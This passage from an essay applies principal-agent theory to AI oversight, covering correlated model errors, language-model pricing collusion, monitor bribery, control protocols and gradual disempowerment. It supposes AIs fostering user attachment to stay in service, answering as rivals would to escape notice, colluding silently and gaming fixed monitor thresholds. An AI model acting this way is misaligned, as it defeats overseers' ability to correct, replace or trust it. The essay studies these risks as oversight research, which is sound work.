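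Users may also resist a replacement. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Replacing the model was technically easy, but many users had grown attached to it. An AI trying to stay in service could encourage such attachment.

People may lose the skills they would need to take work back from AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argued in July 2026 that people stay competent through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gives them that practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the feel for what a contract has left out.

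There is some evidence of this in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in about 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study does not prove that the AI caused the decline.

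Losing skills weakens people's position, much as a poor fall-back weakened the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The worse people become at working without an AI, the more they will put up with to keep it. Even if each person relies on the AI for sensible reasons, together they can make it too hard to stop using it. A company that stopped using AI would also lose business to rivals that kept it, so companies that would all prefer to depend on it less may be unable to cut back.

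A principal can make leaving easier by accepting some inefficiency. The World Economic Forum suggests regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. An organization could also use two suppliers or keep an older system ready to run. All three measures cost money every year and seem wasteful until the organization needs to leave.

### What to compare an AI with

An overseer that cannot stop using an AI could still compare its work with that of others by giving the same task to an earlier version, a rival developer's model or another copy of the same AI.

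An earlier version of a model has the advantage that people already have experience with it. If the new model recommends a very different medicine from the old one's choice, the overseer has a reason to look more closely. But a more capable model should sometimes disagree with a less capable one, and the comparison does not show whether the new answer is a discovery or a mistake. The old model also becomes less helpful as the difference in capability grows.

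Comparing a model's answers with those of its copies mostly catches random mistakes. If a model makes a random mistake on 1% of cases, a majority of three independent runs will be wrong on only about 0.03%. If it makes the mistake because of something it learned in training, all three copies will probably make it too, and the majority will still be wrong on near 1% of cases.

Rival models seem more promising because different companies built them, but that may not make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options,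 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

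Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A useful measure therefore counts only agreement beyond that. If the models match on 91% of questions, they have half of the extra agreement that was possible:

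(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this older measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each answer. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and again found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

Part of this trend may come from errors in the tests. A 2024 study estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, which supplied the questions for the 71 models, contain an error. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and the researchers will count that as a shared mistake. As models become more accurate, faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Faulty questions probably cannot explain all of the agreement, since weaker models also agree far more than chance would predict.

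Similar models are also poor judges of each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. These results are correlations, and the models are now old.

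Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too. It underrates models better than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know the answer. A weaker judge could therefore give a highly capable AI a lower rating because of its correct answers.

Newer models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so it was rare for all 15 to be wrong. Instead of relying on the vote, an overseer could have investigated the questions on which the models disagreed, provided she had an independent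 way to find the answer.

She could not assume that unanimous mistakes would always be so rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others. No model in these studies had anything to gain by agreeing with the others. But a model that wanted to escape notice could give the answer it expected its rivals to give.

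### High prices without an agreement

Rivals can stop competing without talking to each other. Suppose two shops each earn £100 a day when both charge low prices and £150 when both charge high prices. If one undercuts the other, it earns £200 that day, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both earn £100. The first shop gains £50 once and loses £50 on every later day that the price war lasts. If each expects the war to last more than a day, neither cuts its price. They never made an agreement, so competition law, which mostly forbids agreements, may not apply.

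Simple programs can learn on their own to keep prices high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of pricing programs repeatedly set prices against each other, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through their prices. The programs typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Some economists doubted that the result would matter in real markets because the programs needed very long training.

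Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. They traced part of the behaviour to concerns about starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

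There is less evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins did not rise when only one seemed to have adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter when both had. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, so the results are somewhat uncertain.

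Tacit collusion would also weaken a yardstick. If overseers judged several AIs against each other, each would look acceptable as long as none worked much harder than the rest, as with the three firms whose costs all rose to 14. An AI that did better would raise the standard for all of them, which would be a reason to hold back if it cared about future comparisons. The pricing experiments do not show that AIs would care about this, because the agents in them were instructed to seek profit.

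### What cheap copying changes

Copying makes some kinds of competition much stronger for developers than for shareholders. A board may need months to find a new chief executive, and it can never see how two candidates would have run the same company in the same year. A developer can start a new copy of a model in seconds. It can also give ten models the same problem and keep the best answer, or test a new model on last year's decisions before deploying it. Because any copy can be replaced, no single copy has much bargaining power. If several developers offer similar models, competition should also push the price towards the cost of running them.

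*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* lists conditions that make agents harder to manage. One is that the agent is unique, so by that standard an AI that anyone can copy should be easier to manage than a brilliant finance chief. But another is that agents can easily coordinate. Copies may not need to send messages to do this, because each can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

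Copying also reduces the number of independent opinions. Suppose each of n judges makes errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. With a correlation of 0.9, no number of judges is worth more than 1.1. (This correlation is not the same as the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured, so those rates cannot go straight into the formula.)

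Kim and colleagues simulated how this affects people who depend on several supposedly separate judges. In their simulation, up to 20 employers each interview a quarter of the applicants. If all 20 chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom the models ranked too low had little chance of finding an employer that disagreed.

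Dismissal loses much of its value for the same reason. A board that fires a dishonest manager can hire a different person, but an overseer who shuts down a dishonest copy of an AI and starts another gets the same dishonesty. A rival's model may not be much better if its developer used similar data and methods. The overseer can still choose the cheapest supplier and catch accidental errors, which is enough for most ordinary work. But to replace an AI because of its aims, she needs one that was trained differently, and competition may not supply it if customers pay only for performance.

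Water regulators faced a smaller version of this problem when companies wanted to merge, and English law requires the authorities to weigh the loss of a company they can compare with the others. When two AI developers want to merge, governments could likewise consider how different the remaining models would be. They could also pay for a model that is slightly worse but makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A weaker checker can therefore add something a stronger one lacks, as long as it is not a near copy.

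## Dividing power among bodies that check one another

Constitutions give some rivals the power to stop one another, whereas a well-run water company makes a badly run one look worse but can't stop it from polluting a river. A president can veto a bill, a legislature can refuse the president money, and a court can strike down a law that both have approved. Citizens benefit from these checks without knowing how to draft a budget, as long as each body knows roughly what the others know and has a reason to resist them.

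### Ambition against ambition

In 1788, while Americans were debating whether to adopt their Constitution, James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* that each branch of government needs both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. A veto is one such means. Officials have a motive when their standing is tied to that of their office, as when a senator who lets the president spend money without permission makes his own job less important.

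Madison also wanted the branches to have as little say as possible in appointing each other's members, and no control over each other's pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling indebted to whoever appointed him. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, elected in different ways. He saw all this as an extra precaution and still regarded dependence on the people as the "primary" control on government.

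How much several checks add depends on how independent they are. Suppose three bodies must all approve a measure, and each rejects 80% of bad measures and 10% of good ones. If they judge independently, fewer than 1% of bad measures pass (0.2³ = 0.008), but only 73% of good ones do (0.9³ = 0.729). If all three always think alike, 20% of bad measures pass, the same as with one body, so the other two only add expense.

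### Letting opponents supply the facts

Rivals can also inform a principal who knows very little. In Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 disclosure models, the buyer had to be suspicious of whatever a seller left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties could replace that suspicion.

An official might have to decide how many hours an engine is allowed to fly between overhauls. If she saw all the test results, she would choose 5,000. Airlines want a higher number and repair firms want a lower one. Both know all the results and can prove them, but she doesn't know which tests exist and naively believes that the results on her desk are the only ones.

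If the airlines show her only the good results, she will lean towards 7,000 hours. The repair firms would prefer 5,000, and can get her to choose it by showing her the other results. If the repair firms show her only the failures and she leans towards 3,000, the airlines have the same reason to show her the rest. Any decision other than 5,000 gives one side a reason to reveal what the other left out, so she ends up choosing 5,000, as a fully informed official would.

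For each possible wrong decision, the argument needs someone who knows the facts and prefers the right one. If the airlines bought the repair firms, nobody would correct the figure of 7,000. The parties don't need opposed interests if the official is trying to serve them, because a worse decision then harms at least one of them. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a well-informed and sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition, while in some settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

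The parties must also be able to prove their claims at little cost. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, adding an informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off. Each party has less reason to disclose if it expects the others' evidence to correct the decision-maker anyway.

Evidence can deter neglect even if a determined liar could forge it, because forging it can cost more than producing it honestly. In Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, the law sets a fine according to the evidence a party presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. A firm that maintained its engines can assemble the records cheaply, whereas one that did not has to invent them. Such evidence would be less useful against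 an AI that could fabricate a convincing maintenance history as easily as an honest firm could print a real one.

### What it costs to keep a monitor honest

Everything so far assumes that the rivals do not collude. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies what happens when a monitor and the agent it watches can make a secret deal. Its model has three levels, for example an owner, a production engineer and a worker. The engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample of the worker's output, while the owner sees only how many pieces arrive.

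If the owner can observe every payment, she can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and set the worker's pay according to the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can gain by reporting no faults and sharing the money. Paying the pair more when the engineer reports faults would give the worker a reason to create faults. In Tirole's extreme example, the owner does no better with the engineer than without him. She can do better if she later learns something about quality herself, for instance from customers' complaints, because she can then tie the engineer's pay to that.

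Secret rewards need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, it was very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops. The foremen mostly sided with the employees.

A principal can try to outbid an agent who would bribe the monitor. If the agent gains 100 from a hidden violation, and a fifth of any bribe is lost because secret payments are awkward to make, the monitor can receive at most 80 for keeping quiet. The principal must therefore pay him more than 80 for reporting the violation. This payment rises with the stakes, so when the violation is worth 100 million, an honest report costs more than 80 million. The one-fifth loss is only an illustration, because in Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* the cost of such deals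 depends on the stakes, the accuracy of the monitoring and the monitor's dislike of risk.

Large rewards also give the monitor and the agent a reason to stage violations. With a reward of 81, the monitor could pass almost 65 to an agent who agreed to be caught. A fine of 200 would deter this, but the agent would then pay up to 300 to avoid a report, so the reward would have to exceed 240. With a reward of 241, the monitor could pass the agent about 193, which is still less than the fine.

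Dividing the monitor's job among independent monitors lowers the reward the principal has to offer. Suppose four monitors see the same violation, and the principal pays only the first to report it. To keep all four quiet, the agent has to match the reward for each of them. It can deliver at most 80 in total, or 20 each, so a reward of 21 is enough. If the four can agree to stay silent and share the bribe, the reward again has to be more than 80.

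An agent can also bribe the monitor before there is anything to report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the monitor in advance not to investigate. This should matter most where investigating takes the most effort, because the monitor avoids that effort and also receives the bribe.

Tirole thought that long relationships help such coalitions, since people who will meet again can trust each other to return a favour. This could explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. It could also explain why they favour impersonal rules, which leave a monitor with less discretion to trade for favours. Both remedies waste knowledge, because a new official knows less than the one he replaced and impersonal rules make no use of what either official could have noticed.

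### Armies that could remove their masters

An army is the hardest agent for any principal to control, since it could overthrow the government that pays it. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treated civilian leaders as principals and the armed forces as their agents. Officers who dislike a policy can delay it, leak to the press or exaggerate its cost. Whether they do depends on how far they disagree with the civilians, how closely the civilians watch them and whether they expect punishment. Feaver used this to explain the friction between American officers and President Clinton in the 1990s. He also insisted that civilians have a right to be wrong, so a general who understands a war better than the president should give his advice and then obey.

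The threat of punishment deters everyday disobedience in a country where officers already accept that civilians may punish them, but it does little to deter officers who are about to arrest those civilians.

Many rulers have therefore created a second armed force to watch the first. Saudi Arabia has long kept a National Guard outside the regular army's chain of command, and Saddam Hussein relied on the Republican Guard in Iraq. Erica De Bruin found in 2018 that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with such forces, but that creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year. The army has a reason to act before its new rival is ready. The method also weakens a country's defence. Caitlin Talmadge has argued that armies organized to prevent coups often fight badly, because their rulers restrict training and communication between units.

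Democracies divide authority over the army more than they divide the army itself. The American Constitution makes the president commander of the army but lets only Congress fund it, for no more than two years at a time. If Congress does nothing, the money runs out. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a default budget of zero hurt voters because only the agency could write proposals, whereas here Congress writes them.

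Still, a clause about money would not physically stop an army. Civilian control in stable democracies also depends on officers who believe they should obey and soldiers who might refuse to join a coup. Such control shows that an agent with overwhelming force can remain under control for centuries, but it is poor evidence that dividing formal authority would be enough without those beliefs.

### Legislators who side with the president

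A body can keep all its powers but lose the motive to use them. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that this happened in the United States soon after Madison wrote. Madison had expected politicians to defend the branch they served in. Once national parties formed, a senator's career depended more on his party than on the Senate's authority, and senators could lose their seats if a president from their own party failed.

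Levinson and Pildes concluded that America has two systems of government. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, the branches check each other strongly, sometimes to the point of deadlock. When one party holds both, Congress has the same committees and power to demand documents, but much less reason to use them.

The evidence mostly supports them. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that, since the Second World War, Congress had held high-profile investigations about as often under one-party government as under divided government. Using data up to 2006, Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz found that divided government led to more investigations, particularly in the House of Representatives. Parties had become more unified since the years Mayhew studied, which may account for part of the difference.

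Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the opposition some powers of oversight. Germany already does this, since a quarter of the members of its parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The rule gives the power to start an investigation to people who have a motive to use it. The number of separate offices is therefore a poor guide to the number of checks, because two offices whose holders gain and lose together may amount to only one check.

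### AIs that watch one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin applied Madison's idea to AI in a 2023 essay for *Wired*. He proposed that AIs should be separate individuals with verifiable identities, and that they should compete with each other and benefit from exposing each other's misdeeds. Brin compares this to hiring a lawyer when another lawyer attacks you. You need someone who is as clever as your opponent and has a reason to take your side.

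In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on advanced technology since the 1980s, argued that people could make it hard for very capable AIs to collude, which many writers had assumed they would do. People could train the systems differently and give them narrow tasks, with no memory from one task to the next. Some systems would propose plans and others would look for flaws, and they could not contact each other freely. A conspiracy would then need many participants to trust each other without any way to build that trust, and any one of them could expose it.

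In 2023, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tested a related precaution, using one copy of a model to review programs into which another copy might have deliberately inserted flaws. The researchers mixed in programs with flaws they already knew about. A reviewer colluding with the other copy could not easily tell the planted flaws from the real ones, so it risked exposure whenever it approved a flawed program. This is much like tying the production engineer's pay to customers' complaints, because in both cases the principal uses a few facts she knows independently to test a monitor she cannot otherwise judge.

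In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues put more weight on rules and penalties. They argue that AIs that seem safe individually may still collude, so overseers should govern the group from outside. In their proposal, a public document lists what is forbidden and the consequence of each violation. One program looks for violations in the agents' observable conduct, and another applies warnings, fines or suspensions. The scheme is meant to work whatever the agents want, as long as the penalty for a violation outweighs the gain.

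Pierucci and colleagues think this also saves effort. A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, but one set of rules can cover any number of agents without growing. That is an appealing answer to the law of requisite variety, but it assumes the rules already describe the harmful conduct. A group of capable agents could find harms nobody had thought to list.

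### An experiment with fines

In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, the same team (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework by having pairs of AI agents run two competing firms that sold the same two products. Each firm repeatedly decided how much of each product to make, and a larger total supply of a product lowered its price. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each specializing almost entirely in a different product.

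The agents used small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played under three sets of conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing restrained them. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and could warn a firm, take 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it.

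| | No restraint | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and one model colluded more under it. Enforcement worked much better, but the program had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. If p is the chance of detection, S the expected loss from the sanction and G the gain from colluding, deterrence requires

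p × S ≥ G

If agents stand to gain 100 and have a 50% chance of being detected, the sanction must be at least 200 to deter them. If they hide well enough to cut that chance to 1%, the sanction must be at least 10,000, which may be more than they have to lose.

Collusion was hard to hide in this market because the program could see every quantity and price, and the researchers could calculate what fair competition would look like. But they also measured collusion by how concentrated and specialized production became, the same signs the program watched for. An agent that learned to avoid those signs but colluded in another way would have looked honest in the results. The paper acknowledges that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

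The experiment is also only a partial test of whether AIs can check one another, because the detector was ordinary code with fixed rules, which no agent could bribe or persuade. The agents could have acted as rivals but mostly cooperated, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This counts against the hope that AIs from different companies will restrain each other just because they differ. It doesn't refute Brin or Drexler, because nobody rewarded the agents for exposing a partner and both firms stood to profit from silence.

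### Shared aims and human judges

Critics doubt that such rivalry would survive among much more capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that several superintelligent AIs with different goals would probably cooperate with each other and leave people out. They might be able to inspect each other's code and so know which promises to trust, which people could not do. This is speculation about systems that don't exist, and nobody knows whether such inspection is possible. But AIs could share an interest without trusting each other perfectly. If two of them would both gain from weaker human control, neither would have a reason to check the other, much as senators from the president's party can have the power to object to his actions but no reason to use it.

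Training makes this more likely among AIs than among people. Madison wanted the branches of government to have separate sources of appointment, but one developer may train both an AI and its monitor, and even rival developers' models make correlated errors. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an AI may also lack the concern for reputation and the moral scruples that help keep human officials honest, and they conclude that formal penalties must provide all the restraint. That is difficult, because a fine restrains an AI only if the AI cares about what the fine takes away.

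Even if the AIs remain opponents, people still have to decide which of them is right. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed that two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. People who heard the debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

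The test meets Milgrom and Roberts's conditions of opposed parties, provable facts and a judge who could understand the evidence once she saw it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got less clear results the same year, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the judge lacked access to a text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was less capable. An official can read a test result that a repair firm gives her, but if two AIs disagree about a proof she cannot follow, she may not know which to believe even with the whole record in front of her.

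## Organizations are made of people and need people

The FTC's lawyers, Enron's executives and the Indonesian villagers who built roads all had families and reputations, and any of them could go to prison. Their organizations also needed other people as staff, taxpayers or customers. If these two facts explain much of why organizations stayed governable, then auditors and elections contributed less than people who cite the precedent assume, and may contribute even less when the agent is an AI.

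### What human members contribute

Employees have aims that their employer did not give them. An aircraft maker's engineers want their salaries, but they also fly on its aircraft and do not want to kill strangers. A plan that would harm nearly everyone would also harm the staff and their children, so it would be hard to find people to carry it out. Staff reluctance gives weaker protection when the harm falls on others. Tobacco companies had no trouble hiring salesmen long after doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer.

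The law can also punish an organization's members individually. Suppose a bribe would win a company a $50 million contract and its sales manager a $50,000 bonus. The company might treat a possible fine as a business expense, but the manager has to weigh his bonus against the risk of prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) explains that under ordinary agency law, an agent remains personally liable for unlawful acts his principal ordered, so the manager cannot excuse himself by saying he was following orders.

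An organization's members can refuse an order or tell outsiders about it. In August 1991, when hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But people often obey terrible orders even when they could safely refuse. In July 1942, a German police battalion was ordered to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and its commander let his older men opt out. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men did so at first.

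One person is enough to expose a plot. If a plot needs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 200 copies of an AI carry it out instead and all make the same choice, with a 1% chance that they expose it, the chance that it stays secret is 99%.

Finally, an organization is limited by how fast its members can think. It can do more work at once by hiring, but people still have to read reports and persuade their colleagues. Congress had time to restrain the FTC partly because the FTC needed years to make a rule.

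### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some writers think people already live with superhuman agents that have the wrong goals. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as slow artificial intelligences, and Ted Chiang compared technology companies to an AI that pursues one goal whatever the damage. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in 2022 that if superhuman agents with the wrong goals were bound to destroy humanity, corporations ought to look much more dangerous than they do. States are less reassuring, since they have committed genocides and built thousands of nuclear weapons.

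Yudkowsky thinks the comparison hides the differences that matter. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because different people can work on the wings, engines and software at the same time. Adding people helps much less when the work cannot be split up. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like chess than aircraft design, so a company is usually a worse strategist than its cleverest employee.

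A company can ask many people for ideas and pick the best, but the returns diminish. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten ideas will then average about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Even these gains depend on managers recognizing the best idea.

Yudkowsky's main contrasts are these:

| | A corporation | A superintelligence |
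|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Rarely better than its best people | Could find plans no person would think of |
| Speed | No faster than its staff | Could think and act far faster |
| Growth | Hires people, who must explain things to each other | Could enlarge one mind or run copies that cooperate perfectly |
| Self-improvement | Cannot redesign its employees' brains | Could improve its own algorithms |
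| Rivals | Faces companies and governments of equal or greater strength | Could get far ahead of its nearest rival |
| Unity | Staff have their own interests and fear personal penalties | Could pursue one goal without reluctant staff |

The right-hand column is a prediction, and nobody knows whether one AI could get so far ahead of its rivals. The left-hand column is easier to check and already weakens Grace's argument. Corporations may have done limited damage because they are slow, divided and surrounded by equals, in which case their record is weak evidence about an agent that is none of these. The limits on states are also loose, since human officials and soldiers carried out the genocides.

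### Governments that need their people less

Even an organization made of people can neglect everyone outside it unless it needs them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need protects people more than they realize. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because economies and states cannot run without them. A government that relies on skilled taxpayers has a reason to fund schools, and one that relies on soldiers cannot treat their families too badly.

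Suppose AI did most of the work, taxes on its profits replaced taxes on wages, and AI also ran the police. Elections might continue, but politicians would have fewer reasons to respect the results. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen without any AI rebelling, as long as companies and governments keep adopting AI because their competitors do. Obvious remedies can make the problem worse. For example, state support for people who have lost their jobs makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

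Oil states offer a partial test, because a government that can sell oil has less need of its people's taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth tended to make them less democratic. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each: low taxes and generous spending may reduce the demand for accountability, oil money may pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually favour democracy.

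Only the part about taxes bears directly on whether a government needs its people, and it is disputed. Ross cites John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who saw little evidence for it in the region. In his view, heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the broader finding in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they found no harm to democracy from oil once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They argue that this is because governments in developing countries did not capture the oil income until the 1970s. Ranjit Lall handled the missing data differently and also found a negative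 relationship between oil and democracy after that change, though not every reanalysis has supported his result.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) report in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Some would have done so anyway, so the change relative to the general trend is a better guide. By that measure, these countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

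There are many exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although fuel exports made up about 13% of its economy in Ross's figures, slightly more than in Iran. Oil money helped Venezuela remain a democracy for decades, but the country later ceased to be one.

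Oil income therefore probably helps undemocratic governments survive, but its effect on established democracies is much less clear. This modestly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. However, oil replaces only tax revenue. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and protect its rulers, and AI might replace those people too.

Boards of directors could lose influence over chief executives in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chief executive who cannot assess a deal may ask the board for help. Asking raises her risk of dismissal because it suggests that she is less able than the board thought. If an AI can assess the deal, she can get help privately, and the board learns less. Shareholders then do best to choose a friendlier board, so that she will still bring it problems, but a friendlier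 board also monitors her less. Giving the board its own AI only partly offsets this unless AI helps directors considerably more than it helps her. Nobody has yet tested the model on real boards, but it describes a source of information that none of the formal mechanisms supplies, which is what managers tell their overseers because they want something from them.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

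David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, broadly accepts the danger but doubts that it is new in kind. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well institutions served people in the past. People often benefited from systems that were poorly aligned with their interests, such as economies that grew while inequality rose. Corporations stayed within bounds because they had to persuade humans to act, because staff could expose them, and because the law could hold the people responsible to account. He sees an AI that escaped those limits and harmed people as a familiar case of an AI with the wrong aims. He also complains that Kulveit and colleagues do not explain why solving the technical problem of giving AI the right aims would also remove the danger they describe. They propose keeping people involved in decisions instead, which he thinks would not help if powerful AIs with the wrong aims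 were otherwise in charge.

One of them replied, correctly, that their argument already includes the limits on organizations that run on people. The disagreement is mainly about whether well-behaved AIs would be enough. Even if every AI faithfully served its owner, a ruler with an obedient AI police force would need his citizens less. Manheim is more persuasive about the last step, in which states turn against everyone, including rulers, because AIs that reliably served their owners seem unlikely to allow that.

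Another objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Workers who lose their jobs may strike or vote for bans, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI may cause political conflict before it arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely. But protest works best while the protesters can still withhold something, so it would need to come early.

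### A company with its own army

The English East India Company shows how much an organization's human members and its dependence on people can restrain it, even when it is very powerful. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By 1765 it had defeated the rulers of Bengal and won the right to collect taxes there, and by the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. A letter between London and India could take six months to arrive, so the Company's officers in India could start a war before the directors knew of any quarrel.

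The company's staff were human, but that did little to help the people of Bengal. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population. Warren Hastings, who later governed Bengal for the company, estimated that at least a third had died. He also reported that the company still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

Parliament was able to intervene in the East India Company when the company ran out of money in 1772. In return for a loan of £1.4 million, the company had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. An Act of 1784 put the company's political and military affairs under a board of ministers. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The government did not take over the company's territory and army until 1858, after many of its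 Indian soldiers had rebelled.

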